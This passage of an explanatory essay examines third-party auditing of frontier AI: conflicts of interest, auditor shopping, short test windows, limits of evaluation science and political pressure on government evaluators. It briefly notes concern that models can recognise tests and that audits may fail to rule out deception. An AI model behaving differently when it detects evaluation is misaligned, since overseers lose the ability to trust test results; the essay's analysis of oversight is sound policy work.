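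Registration may lead a hurried official to take the state's credential as a sign that an AI product is safe, even though SB 813 requires the state to declare on its website that publishing criteria for auditors is not an endorsement of any AI system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior.

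### When the developer chooses and pays

Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR described a similar "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports. Both admissions go against the evaluators' own interest.

METR takes no fees from AI companies, but NPR notes that it depends on them for access to unreleased models, shares a building with some of their staff, and has disclosed that people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. An official who doesn't know about such ties can't allow for them and will give a report too much weight.

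Even honest auditors can produce a misleading result if the company chooses among them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Suppose three unbiased auditors each estimate a risk with a typical random error of a factor of about three. If the company publishes only the lowest estimate, it will on average understate the risk by a factor of about 2.7, or 3.8 with five auditors. Each auditor could still truthfully say that the company had no influence over its work.

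Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. This would make evaluators less financially dependent on developers, but developers could still shop around unless someone else picked the evaluator. California's experts partly addressed this by suggesting that the state assign auditors. They also proposed a surcharge on audit fees, but to fund a public computing programme rather than the auditors. If audits stayed voluntary, a surcharge would give companies another reason to avoid them.

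In an experiment at some of the Gujarat factories, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them at once.

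The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney, but two competent, careful teams can disagree about how dangerous a model is. Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted laws on independent verification, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. If only three of them can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, random assignment would still send the same three back to the same few companies.

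*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body might catch lenient auditors by comparing their reports on similar models, even without knowing any model's true risk.

### Too little time, or too close a relationship

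Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five working days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its testing and disclosed the shortfall. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI systems' abilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

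Suppose the regulator in the earlier example would give an unbiased 20-day evaluation a weight of 0.8. If random errors average out over time, a four-day evaluation has five times the squared error, and under the formula for weight, its weight falls to 0.44. She gave the same weight to a source she thought might be biased by a factor of ten in either direction. A developer could therefore reduce an evaluation's weight as much by shortening it as by creating doubts about the evaluator's honesty.

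Embedding evaluators inside an AI company would give them more time and better access. In mid-September Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access much like an employee's. But another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote its products to businesses. NPR found that the two companies didn't mention this possible conflict of interest in their press releases, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions.

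Accenture's evaluators might make smaller random errors than SecureBio could in four days. But the regulator would gain little from that if she thought their commercial tie to the company could bias their estimate by a factor of ten. The company could help by publishing the terms of the contract and letting the evaluators report to the government without its approval.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators made similar demands in a September letter, asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, leave editorial control with the evaluators, and use evaluators who disclose and limit their conflicts of interest. With several groups, an official could compare reports, and if a company fell out with one group, the others would still evaluate it. A company may reasonably object that each additional outsider with full access could leak its secrets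 or its models.

Legal requirements would strengthen the evaluators' position, because a developer could no longer refuse to be tested. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal duty, which makes it harder for an assessor to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong rules can prevent these. Who is right may depend on how much the rule leaves to the company. A rule that requires companies to give auditors certain records and at least 20 working days is harder to satisfy with a narrow audit than one that only requires an audit.

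### What an audit can establish

Even a fully independent evaluator with plenty of time would be limited by the weak science of AI evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that accuracy gets worse as tests move from a single model to systems of interacting agents. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, worries that models can recognise tests, a concern the International AI Safety Report also raises.

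Some audits fail because they check the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay on extinction forecasts discussed earlier, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors find it hard to build tests that measure what they intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

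Tests can still be informative. Even Mallen, who works on the danger of losing control of AI, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue some goal that extends far beyond the task.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors attach one of four assurance levels to each report. At the lowest level they rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. These labels would help officials distinguish a brief review from a deep investigation, though the army captains in Samet's study interpreted the same grades very differently. The paper also recommends that findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which can happen within days or weeks of an audit. An annual audit like the one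 in Illinois suits a company's management and security better than it suits a model that the company may replace in three months.

An audit of the company can be more reliable than a test of the model. An auditor can check the records to see whether staff investigated an alert or whether a team had the power to stop a release. The breach at Hugging Face followed three warnings inside OpenAI, and an auditor could have found all three without predicting anything about AI. Officials could therefore reasonably give auditors a lot of weight on what a company did and much less on what its next model will do. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues likewise want audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology.

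### Evaluators who work for the government

A government evaluator depends on politicians rather than on developers' fees. The American one belongs to the Commerce Department and has changed its name twice since Trump returned to office. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, points out that its mission after the first change included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An agency with that job has some reason to find that American models are safe.

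In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre has no permanent director, after one lost the job within days in April and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

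The claim about the White House rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the Associated Press doesn't report that anyone has changed a finding. Some people think the arrangement could help the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. But the evidence for the end of publication doesn't depend on anonymous sources, and the change hurts outsiders whatever the reason, because they can't give weight to findings they never see.

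Selective publication would be harder to notice than silence. Suppose the centre tests 40 models and finds ten of them dangerous. If it publishes all 30 reassuring reports but only five of the alarming ones, 14% of the published reports would be alarming, compared with 25% of all the results, even if every published report is accurate. The centre could protect its credibility by announcing each test before it knows the result, because a reader with a list of all the models tested could guess what the missing reports contained.

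Political pressure can also push towards alarm. Newsom, who wants the power to shut models down, is widely expected to run for president. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks the same week the recommendations appeared. If the state assigned auditors, as the experts suggested, a developer might suspect it of choosing harsh ones. Choosing auditors at random from a licensed pool would ease that suspicion more than letting an official choose.

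Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, wants the government to explain its AI safety decisions publicly. Siegel-Singh wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Neither proposal would bind a president who prefers secrecy. Toh notes that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a matter of national security, which makes secrecy easier to defend.

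Officials elsewhere can also rely on more than one government. The White House and Downing Street have little control over each other's tests, so agreement between the two would be worth more than two reports from either. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, thinks mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest developers to cooperate. O'Shaughnessy expects an international system to be very hard to build until the United States has a national one, since most of the leading developers are American and could refuse foreign evaluators access.
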